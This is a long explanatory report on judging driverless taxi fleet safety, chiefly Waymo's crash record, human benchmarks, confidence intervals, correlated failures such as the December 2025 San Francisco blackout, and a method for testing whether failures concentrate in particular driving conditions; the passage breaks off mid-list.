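# Correlated failure in driverless cars: judging whether a fleet that is safer on average is safe where its failures concentrate

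## How driverless fleets work and how the safety-on-average argument runs

A driverless car does all of its own driving, with nobody in the driver's seat and nobody steering it remotely. Companies run these cars in fleets, mostly as taxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, supplies most of the public evidence on how these fleets perform. Its service areas include Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In February 2026, its roughly 3,000 cars were driving more than four million miles a week.

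Defenders of these fleets usually compare averages. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, to June 2026, than its benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison doesn't show where or when the remaining failures happen. The cars in a fleet run much the same software and depend on the same support staff, so a fleet with a very good average may still fail repeatedly in one kind of place, or in many places on one evening.

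### What the car does by itself

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the driving. *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rulebook, requires the system to be capable of performing the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising objects and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights and horn. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip.

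Engineers often divide the work into sensing, planning and acting, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do. Prediction is usually worth separating out as well. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van:

1. Sense: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that locates the cyclist and the van and estimates their speeds.
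2. Predict: the software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van.
3. Plan: the software picks a manoeuvre, here slowing down to leave room, and turns it into a path and a speed.
4. Act: the steering, brakes and motor carry out the plan, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data.

An error early in the cycle undermines the later steps. If the sensing software misses a traffic cone, the planning software may work flawlessly but with a wrong picture of the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, point out that a car with no broken part and no ordinary software bug can still crash because its decision logic is bad. Replacing a component does not fix that logic, and every car that uses it has the same flaw.

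No driverless system is approved to drive everywhere. Each has an operating domain (engineers write "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, hours, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft United Nations regulation, lists what a manufacturer would have to describe: geographic limits, road types and their condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the car will meet. A regulator can also shrink the domain later. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department may restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather when public safety requires it. When a trip cannot safely continue, the system has to reach a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition".

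The operating domain defines where the car may drive, but the car may not drive equally well everywhere inside it. The same domain can include a city street at noon and that street with half its lanes coned off.

### Remote assistance

When the software is uncertain about a situation, the car can send a question over a network link to a member of staff. This is called remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The assistant looks at live camera views and a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected, then confirms which lane the cones are meant to close. In harder cases, the assistant can propose a path.

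California's rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who brake and steer in real time. Waymo says it has no remote drivers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests, and the software can use or reject their answers. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 cars, which is plenty as long as few cars need help at once.

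Remote assistance has other limits too. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that during an emergency a local police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistants should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. That seems right, and it makes the remote staff a part of the system that all the cars in a fleet share.

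### One driver, copied

Three thousand cars on one software release differ far less than the same number of human taxi drivers, who vary in training, eyesight, habits and how well they slept. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, most of the others will probably read it correctly. The cars will tend to do the same thing in the same scene, right or wrong. This fits the way Waymo writes of "the Waymo Driver", in the singular, and credits it with the cumulative experience of hundreds of human lifetimes.

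Copying the same software to every car has an advantage. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that a human who illegally passes a school bus may or may not learn from it, whereas a properly validated update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet. The same article mentions that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some of them entered closed freeway construction zones, a case of one repair for a weakness shared by thousands of cars.

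Older software research gives some reason to expect programs to share failures even when they are not exact copies. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews experiments in which researchers drew pairs of programs from a common pool and found that their failures were not independent. The result held across experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. The usual defence is diversity, meaning backups that work differently from the primary system, which identical copies cannot provide.

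The comparison with a single driver fits faults in the cars' shared logic well, but it fits poorly when a fault is confined to one car, such as a scratched camera. Cars in the same fleet also meet different traffic, one car's lens may be dirty while another's is clean, and an operator may have several software releases on the road.

### The argument in steps

The safety-on-average argument holds that a fleet should operate because its overall rate of harm per mile is below that of human drivers. Written out, with the premises that usually go unspoken, it runs:

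1. Over the miles driven so far, the fleet caused less harm per mile than human drivers did on comparable roads.
2. *Hidden:* the miles driven so far represent the miles to come.
3. *Hidden:* failures are independent enough for the usual error bars to hold.
4. If a fleet will cause less harm per mile than human drivers, it should operate.

Conclusion: the fleet should operate.

Premise 1 has support from outside the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the comparison against sceptics, arguing in part that anyone can download the crash data. Premise 4 is a value judgement. To support it, Waymo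 cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying a system only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

Waymo says the data show an effect on safety "in the places where we currently operate", but it does not claim that the record proves the conclusion. It treats "safe enough" as a separate claim, to be settled before each release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

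The premise that past miles are representative can fail if either the driving conditions or the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise both problems: a company could accumulate easy miles on empty roads, and changing even one line of planning code might introduce a failure that the earlier miles could not have revealed. They conclude that testing must start again from zero after such a change, and they promote their own mathematical safety model as the alternative. Their conclusion is too strict, because a small update rarely invalidates everything the old record showed. Waymo's miles also follow passenger demand in large cities, so they were not driven on empty roads. But Waymo's published record pools all its past software releases, so it describes an average over several versions and is only indirect evidence about the version that will drive next month.

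Waymo computes its confidence intervals from a Poisson model, the standard model for counting events that occur independently at a steady rate. Under that model, ten crashes count as ten pieces of evidence about the rate. If one fault caused all ten crashes in one night, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the intervals are too narrow.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a failure has a small probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in 1/*p* trials is at least *e*⁻², about 14%. So even when trials are independent, a failure-free run of that length is not enough to reliably tell a flawed system from a perfect one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and examines how confident an assessor can be, after millions of miles, that a driverless fleet is as safe as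 the average human driver. That confidence depends on both how many failures occurred and whether they came one after another. A few isolated failures can help, because they are some evidence that failures do not come in runs, and confidence can then grow as the fleet drives more miles without failure.

### Concentration, correlated failure and shift

Three different things can go wrong behind a good average, and people often run them together.

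A fleet's failures concentrate when its failure rate is much higher in some driving conditions than in others. A driving condition is any describable situation on the road, such as a dark traffic signal or heavy rain at dusk. If a fleet fails once per million miles on ordinary streets and thirty times per million miles in coned-off lanes, its failures concentrate in coned-off lanes.

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than independent ones would, because they share a cause. A small example occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before crossing.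 This worked without notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 pm, requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them. Because the cars shared a queue, each request lengthened the wait for later ones, and some cars sat at junctions until Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more over the whole period, though not all of them were related to dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

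Shift is a change over time in how often the cars meet each condition. A fleet that drives 2% of its miles in rain one year and 10% the next has shifted, even if its software hasn't changed.

Any of these can occur without the others:

- Concentration alone: a certain left turn is hard, and each car that attempts it has its own small chance of failing. Failures pile up at that turn, but they arrive singly over the year, and one failure does not make another likelier that day.
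- Correlated failure alone: a faulty update stops cars all over a city at the same minute, in sun and rain, on wide roads and narrow ones. No condition is worse than any other.
- Shift alone: the share of rainy miles rises fivefold, but the cars fail no more often in rain than in the dry. The average does not move.

They can also combine, which makes them more harmful. If more driving takes place in the condition where failures concentrate, the average failure rate will rise, and a storm that puts hundreds of cars into that condition at once can cause correlated failures.

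### The average as a weighted sum

The link between conditions and the average is a short identity. Let *wᵢ* be the share of the fleet's miles in condition *i*, with the shares adding up to 1, and let *rᵢ* be the failure rate in that condition. The average rate *R* is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *wₙrₙ*

Take two conditions and invented figures, with failures counted per million miles:

| Condition | Share of miles | Fleet's rate | Human rate |
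|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | 99% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Roadworks | 1% | 20 | 10 |

The fleet's average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.495 + 0.2 = 0.695. For human drivers with the same mix of miles, it is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.07. The fleet therefore fails 77% less often than human drivers overall but twice as often in roadworks, which account for 1% of its miles and about 29% of its failures.

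In this formula, unequal rates represent concentration and changing shares represent shift. The formula does not represent correlation, because over a long enough period *R* is the same whether the roadworks failures happen one a week or all on one night. Correlation therefore needs a separate calculation.

Waymo already uses a version of the identity, with area as the condition. It weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there, so that a fleet working mostly in dense, crash-prone districts is compared with people driving in those districts.

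A fleet's failure rate in a given condition should be compared with the human rate in the same condition, because human failures concentrate too. People crash more per mile late at night, and alcohol, drowsiness and fog all make them worse drivers. A fleet that fails 20 times per million miles in roadworks and 0.5 times elsewhere would still be an improvement in roadworks if human drivers failed 40 times per million miles there.

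That human figure is often hard to get because it requires human mileage in the condition as well as human crashes. Waymo's source for human mileage gives annual averages, so the company cannot adjust its benchmark for time of day. Alcohol raises a further difficulty because it impairs human drivers but not the software. A benchmark of all drivers at 2 am includes drunk ones, which is reasonable for measuring how the fleet changes present-day safety. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober human driver would want a stricter benchmark, but Waymo says the mileage data to build one are hard to get.

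## What the crash record shows and what it leaves out

The 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271.3 million miles comes from the Safety Impact Hub, a web page that Waymo publishes itself and updates as new federal crash reports come out. The Hub also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected from the human benchmark. These percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with just over 1,000.

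The results for injury crashes differ a good deal between cities:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
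| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies between cities from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71, so most of the difference between the cities comes from the benchmark. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts for the whole fleet. Judging the 82% figure therefore requires judging how Waymo calculated the human benchmark.

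### How Waymo builds the benchmark

For injury crashes, Waymo estimates the human rate in four steps:

1. Count human crashes. Waymo takes police crash records for the counties where its fleet works and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers puts two vehicles in the human record, so counting it once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.
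2. Divide by miles travelled. State agencies estimate how many miles people drive in each county and on which kinds of road.
3. Correct for unreported crashes. A federal estimate holds that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. The recorded rate is then only 68% of the true one, and dividing by 0.68 raises it by about 47%.
4. Reweight by location. This is the weighting by area described earlier, done in cells of about half a square mile. Chen and colleagues published the method in 2024.

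To illustrate the fourth step with invented figures, suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. In the release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) reports that this step raised the actual injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, in data to July 2024, and raised the airbag benchmark by 18%.

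The reweighting seems fair, since a taxi fleet goes where its riders are. The correction for unreported crashes is less reliable because it is a single national estimate, Waymo concedes that reporting may differ by location, and the published error bars don't include the correction's uncertainty. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious crashes or airbag crashes, and if anything this makes human drivers look safer than they are.

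The reduction shrinks but remains without the two adjustments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. If the reweighting is also removed, assuming it raised the human rate by the 29% that Waymo measured in 2024, the reduction is roughly 66%.

Data on the fleet's own crashes come from reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. An injury counts if anybody alleges one. Since June 2025, operators no longer have to report some minor crashes that injure nobody, but they must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. Because no human data match the new thresholds, Waymo has stopped comparing its rate for all crashes, including those with only property damage, with the rate for human drivers.

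### Who has checked the figures

Much of the material is public. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, and Waymo posts files showing its miles in each city and map cell and the category it gave each crash. Outsiders have used this data, and Waymo credits two of them, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes in its October 2024 release. In that release, Waymo also began counting crashes with a reported injury of unknown severity, which added four older crashes to the injury total.

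The method has also been peer reviewed. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious crashes than the human benchmarks. They also broke the results down by crash type, which matters for finding where failures concentrate. The researchers work for Waymo, and the reviewed paper covers about a fifth of today's mileage. The Hub has since applied the same method to more miles.

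The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that found 68% fewer crashes. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, it removed minor crashes from the driverless record instead of adding estimated crashes to the human one. The three researchers read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. At least two of them had to agree. They judged 78% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which covered several companies, too minor to report. That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These judgments are subjective, but they don't use Waymo's correction or its reweighting.

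The two approaches diverge in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, or about 76% fewer counting only crashes with injuries. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. They measured it across the whole urban area, from police reports alone, while Waymo weights its figure towards the busiest districts and corrects it upwards. The years and boundaries differ too, so the two rates are not interchangeable. Still, a fivefold gap in the city that dominates the comparison is a good reason not to rely on the exact 82%. Even if the right benchmark for San Francisco were half of Waymo's figure, the fleet would still have about three quarters fewer injury crashes overall.

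Insurance claims are another measure of crashes, and they do not depend on anyone calling the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. According to NBC Bay Area, they counted nine property-damage claims, where they would have expected 78 from human drivers, and two bodily-injury claims, where they would have expected 26.

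All of these checks depend on trusting Waymo's mileage figures, since no national rule requires companies to report mileage. That is a real gap in the evidence, but it is unlikely to change the conclusion, because Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold for the fleet to be no better than the benchmark on injury crashes.

### Conditions the comparison does not match

The Hub matches the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by place but not by hour. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later study by Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, accounts for the hour using traffic counts from the data company Inrix. It found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 am were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and up to 6.2 times on weekends. Over 127 million miles, the fleet still had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same places at the same hours,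 with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 88%.

Leaving out the time of day does not overstate Waymo's safety benefit, but it hides how much of that benefit comes at night. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that 53% of the injury crashes the fleet avoided would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. A city that allowed driverless taxis only by day would get much less of the safety benefit.

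Other conditions remain unmatched:

- Snow. The fleet's present cities get hardly any, so neither side of the comparison contains it. The record is silent on how the cars would do in a Boston winter.
- Rain and other weather. The Hub compares the same places but does not compare wet hours with wet hours.
- Speed. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the fleet's advantage comes from slower roads.
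- Empty cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the same sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for the average, though it says little about how well the car protects a passenger.

The crash record is harder to interpret for freeways. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the IIHS study, which ended in 2024, and the company launched freeway service in 2025. The Hub describes its comparison as one for surface streets, but its mileage as all driverless miles in the cities where Waymo runs taxis. Waymo does not state whether it excluded freeway miles.

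The published figures allow a partial check. The fleet had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected at the benchmark rate, a difference of 3.10 per million miles. Dividing 841 by 3.10 gives about 271 million miles, the full published total. Either Waymo removed freeway miles before publishing that total, or it is comparing some freeway driving with a benchmark for surface streets. The second would favour the fleet, because freeways are safer per mile. Waymo found that human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways.

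The effect on the average is probably slight. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and human drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile there, the reduction would drop from 82% to about 81%. But there is no separate freeway result, and one can't be inferred from 271.3 million miles of mostly city driving.

### Failures that are not crashes

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, three of the company's taxis had entered a closed, active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another reportedly failed to obey a police vehicle holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

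On the Hub, such a trip adds miles and no crashes. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything therefore slightly lowers the fleet's crash rate. The same goes for a car that illegally passes a school bus, or one that sits at a dark junction and blocks a fire engine, unless somebody crashes into it. These events can put people in danger every time they happen, but they don't raise the crash rate until one ends in a crash.

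Even a crash may be left out of the record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth, a Honda SUV, collided with a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

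Nothing touched the Waymo car, so the Hub leaves this crash out, because it counts only crashes involving contact with a Waymo vehicle. Waymo uses this rule to match the human benchmark, which relies on police records that do not list vehicles nobody hit. The rule is fair for comparing averages, but it is a poor way to find out what a stopped driverless car does to the traffic behind it.

Other road users started most of the crashes that do count. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that involved an injury or an airbag. In 48, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car. In another 24, somebody hit the car from a different direction or drove into its path. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four of the crashes with contact, including one in Santa Monica where a Waymo car hit a child near a school. Most of the possible errors by Waymo's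 cars were errors of caution, such as stopping where a driver should not stop. The accounts are Waymo's own and should be read with some care, but Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an earlier set of 64 crashes, in which Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10.

So the 82% largely measures how rarely other people crash into Waymo's cars. Being hit less often is a benefit, and the cars' careful driving is surely part of the reason. Crashes caused by a flaw in the software are therefore a small part of the total, and their rate could double without changing the 82% much. Someone judging the fleet should ask for separate counts of how often the cars entered closed lanes, passed school buses and blocked roads, each with the number of times the cars faced that situation.

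### What the error bars assume

Waymo gets its 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson model with a standard method called the exact Poisson interval. Under the model, the chance of seeing exactly *k* crashes is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*μ*) *μ*ᵏ / *k*!

where *μ* is the expected number, the rate multiplied by the miles. The method tries out different values of *μ*. The upper limit is the value at which a count as low as the real one would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the value at which a count as high as the real one would be equally unlikely. Dividing both limits by the miles turns them into rates.

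The width of the interval depends on the number of crashes. With about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, it runs from 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below the benchmark of 3.77. With three serious crashes, it runs from 0.002 to 0.032, which is wide in relative terms, but the upper end is only about a seventh of the benchmark of 0.21. With very few crashes, the method cannot settle the comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. The interval for Waymo's rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

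It is reasonable to treat most crashes in this record as independent. When 48 different drivers run into the backs of 48 Waymo cars over seven months, one collision hardly makes the next more likely. But crashes caused by the same software fault are not independent.

### Deaths and the rule of three

If a fleet has had no events of some kind in *n* miles, the same formula gives an upper bound on the true rate, *r*. The chance of seeing no events is *e*^(−*rn*). Setting this equal to 5% gives *rn* = 2.996, so with 95% confidence the rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

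The Hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because Waymo's cars have had none there in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their serious-crash rate is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. Based on the Atlanta data alone, the fleet could still have a higher rate of serious crashes there than human drivers.

Deaths are harder still to assess, because fatal crashes are rare per mile even among human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. Waymo's fleet had none in its 50 million miles to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles for the fleet, nearly three times the human rate. To bring that bound down to the human rate, the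 fleet would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND set out this mileage problem in 2016, in *Driving to Safety*. From the national rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which counts people killed on all roads, they calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but its record includes a death. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital.

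The rule of three no longer applies once an event has occurred. The upper bound is then 4.7/*n* for one event, 6.3/*n* for two and 7.8/*n* for three. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its count of roughly three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, but omits crashes whose police reports Waymo has not yet obtained. Over 271.3 million miles, one fatal crash would put the upper bound at 0.017 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.022. Two would put it at 0.023 and three at 0.029, both above the human rate.

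The comparison also depends on which human crash rate is used. Waymo found that drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. The company says that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison, which seems right. It instead cites a simulation that replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but the simulation tests the software on crashes that human drivers caused, and a driverless fleet may kill people in ways that human drivers do not.

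### What other companies publish

A crash rate needs a count of crashes and a count of miles, and for companies other than Waymo, one of the two is usually missing. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped running driverless cars in October 2023. IIHS counted 41 crashes in Cruise's driverless operation that were serious enough to report to the police, but without the mileage it could not tell whether that number was high or low.

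| Company | Crash information | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Federal reports with written accounts | Yes, by city and by cell |
| Tesla | Federal reports with nearly all details blacked out | Little or none |
| Zoox | Federal reports with written accounts | Little or none |
| Apollo Go (China) | No official public data | A company total only |

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Understanding AI points out that this shows very little, because Tesla redacts its descriptions of the crashes. Amazon's Zoox had five injury crashes over a similar period, some with a test driver on board. Both fleets are far smaller than Waymo's, so even complete data would leave wide error bars for now. Waymo's record can't be used to judge either fleet, because Waymo runs different software.

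Apollo Go is large enough for a proper comparison. It announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that censors remove public posts about driverless car crashes. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars appear to have shut down all over Wuhan at once, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed, but there is no official public count of them.

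## How to test whether failures concentrate in particular conditions

To test whether a fleet's failures concentrate, an assessor needs to know how many failures happened in each driving condition and how much the fleet drove in it. Crash counts by condition are easy to get. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), which mines 2,703 federal crash records, lists fields for weather, lighting, road type and roadworks. Mileage by condition is usually missing, because operators don't have to report how many miles their cars drove in rain, at dusk or past roadworks.

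### The test step by step

1. Define the conditions before looking at the failures. An observer should be able to recognise each condition before anything goes wrong, and the definitions need clear edges. Does a damp road count as wet?
2. Count the failures in each condition, using one definition of a failure throughout.
3. Measure the exposure in each condition. Miles suit conditions that last, such as rain. Encounters suit things a car meets at a single point, such as a dark traffic signal.
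4. Divide failures by exposure to get a rate for each condition, then divide that by the rate in a reference condition, usually the most ordinary one. The result is a rate ratio. Calculate a 95% interval for it.
5. Calculate the same ratio for human drivers and compare the two.

If *a* failures happened in *m* miles of the condition, and *b* failures in *n* miles of the reference condition, the rate ratio is

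*RR* = (*a*/*m*) ÷ (*b*/*n*)

An approximate 95% interval runs from *RR*/*F* to *RR* × *F*, where

*F* = exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

The miles do not appear in *F*, so extra driving narrows the interval only by producing more failures. The approximation is poor when either count is below about five. It also assumes that failures are independent, as Waymo's published intervals do.

### A worked example

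Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles and had 64 injury crashes. The figures are invented, and rates are per million miles.

| Condition | Fleet miles (millions) | Fleet crashes | Fleet rate | Fleet rate ratio (95% interval) | Human rate | Human rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 1 (reference) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Dry, dark | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 1.2 (0.7–2.2) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
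| Wet, daylight | 7 | 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 (0.9–4.6) | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Wet, dark | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 6.0 (2.8–12.6) | 7.5 | 3.0 |

For wet roads after dark, the rate ratio is (9/3) ÷ (30/60) = 6. The square root of 1/9 + 1/30 is 0.38, which makes *F* about 2.11, so the interval runs from 6 ÷ 2.11 to 6 × 2.11.

The fleet's crashes concentrate on wet roads after dark, which account for 3% of its miles and 14% of its crashes. The whole interval for the rate ratio in those conditions lies above 1. The crash rate on wet roads by day is double the reference rate, but seven crashes are too few to rule out chance.

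Human drivers' crashes also concentrate on dark, wet roads, with a ratio of 3. The fleet's ratio is twice that. If the human figures come from enough crashes that their uncertainty is negligible, dividing the fleet's interval by 3 gives an interval of about 0.95 to 4.2 for this factor of two. That interval just includes 1, so the data do not quite establish that the fleet's crashes concentrate there more than human drivers' do.

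The fleet is still safer than human drivers on dark, wet roads, with 3.0 crashes per million miles against 7.5. The exact Poisson interval for nine crashes in three million miles is 1.4 to 5.7 per million, all of it below the human rate. But the fleet's advantage is smaller there, at 60% fewer crashes compared with 80% fewer in dry daylight. An assessor should therefore test separately whether the fleet's failures concentrate in a condition and whether the fleet is worse than human drivers in that condition.

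### Errors that create or hide a concentration

The most common error is to count failures without measuring exposure. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) describes 1,477 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, of which 62% happened in daylight, 81% in clear weather and 94% on dry roads. These figures don't show that clear weather is more dangerous than rain, because nobody knows whether the cars did 60% of their driving in clear weather or 95%. In the same sample, 68% of the crashes happened on weekdays, but weekdays make up 71% of the week. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, list weekdays among the settings where risk factors are concentrated. However, they studied the severity of crashes and the causes of emergency braking, and their result gives no reason to think that a mile driven on a weekday is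 riskier than one driven on the weekend. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which counts federal crash reports by road type, rightly warns against treating such counts as estimates of risk.

Incident counts are also misleading about trends. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents involving automated vehicles fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while the miles driven rose about 3.3-fold. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled even though the rate fell by more than 40%.

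A subtler error is to define a category from known incidents and then count those same incidents in its failure rate. Suppose three cars drive into flooded underpasses one winter. If an assessor creates the category "flooded underpasses" in response and counts those three, the rate is bound to look high. Known incidents can suggest which conditions to test, but the test needs new data. The assessor should exclude the original three incidents and count failures and encounters with flooded underpasses over the following months.

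Splitting the data into many small cells causes false alarms. If an assessor tests 20 conditions that are all equally safe, each with a 95% interval, the chance that at least one looks different is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing fewer conditions or using wider intervals reduces this risk. The worked example has three comparisons, so 98.3% intervals would keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. The interval for dark, wet roads would then be 2.4 to 14.9, which still excludes 1.

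Small cells can also hide a real problem. A fleet with no crashes in one million miles of fog could, by the rule of three, have a true rate as high as 3 per million miles, which is six times the dry-daylight rate in the example. A fleet that copes with something harder may still fail in fog. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a harder test and then fail an easier one of the same kind. Commercial systems may be more consistent, but an assessor would need evidence of that.

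Differences in reporting can produce a concentration out of nothing. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes reported by all US operators from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and ran into several of these differences:

- Towing. If an assessor treats any crash with a towed vehicle as serious, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious driverless crashes as of human ones. But operators tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, damaged or not. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained, and sideswipes went from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.
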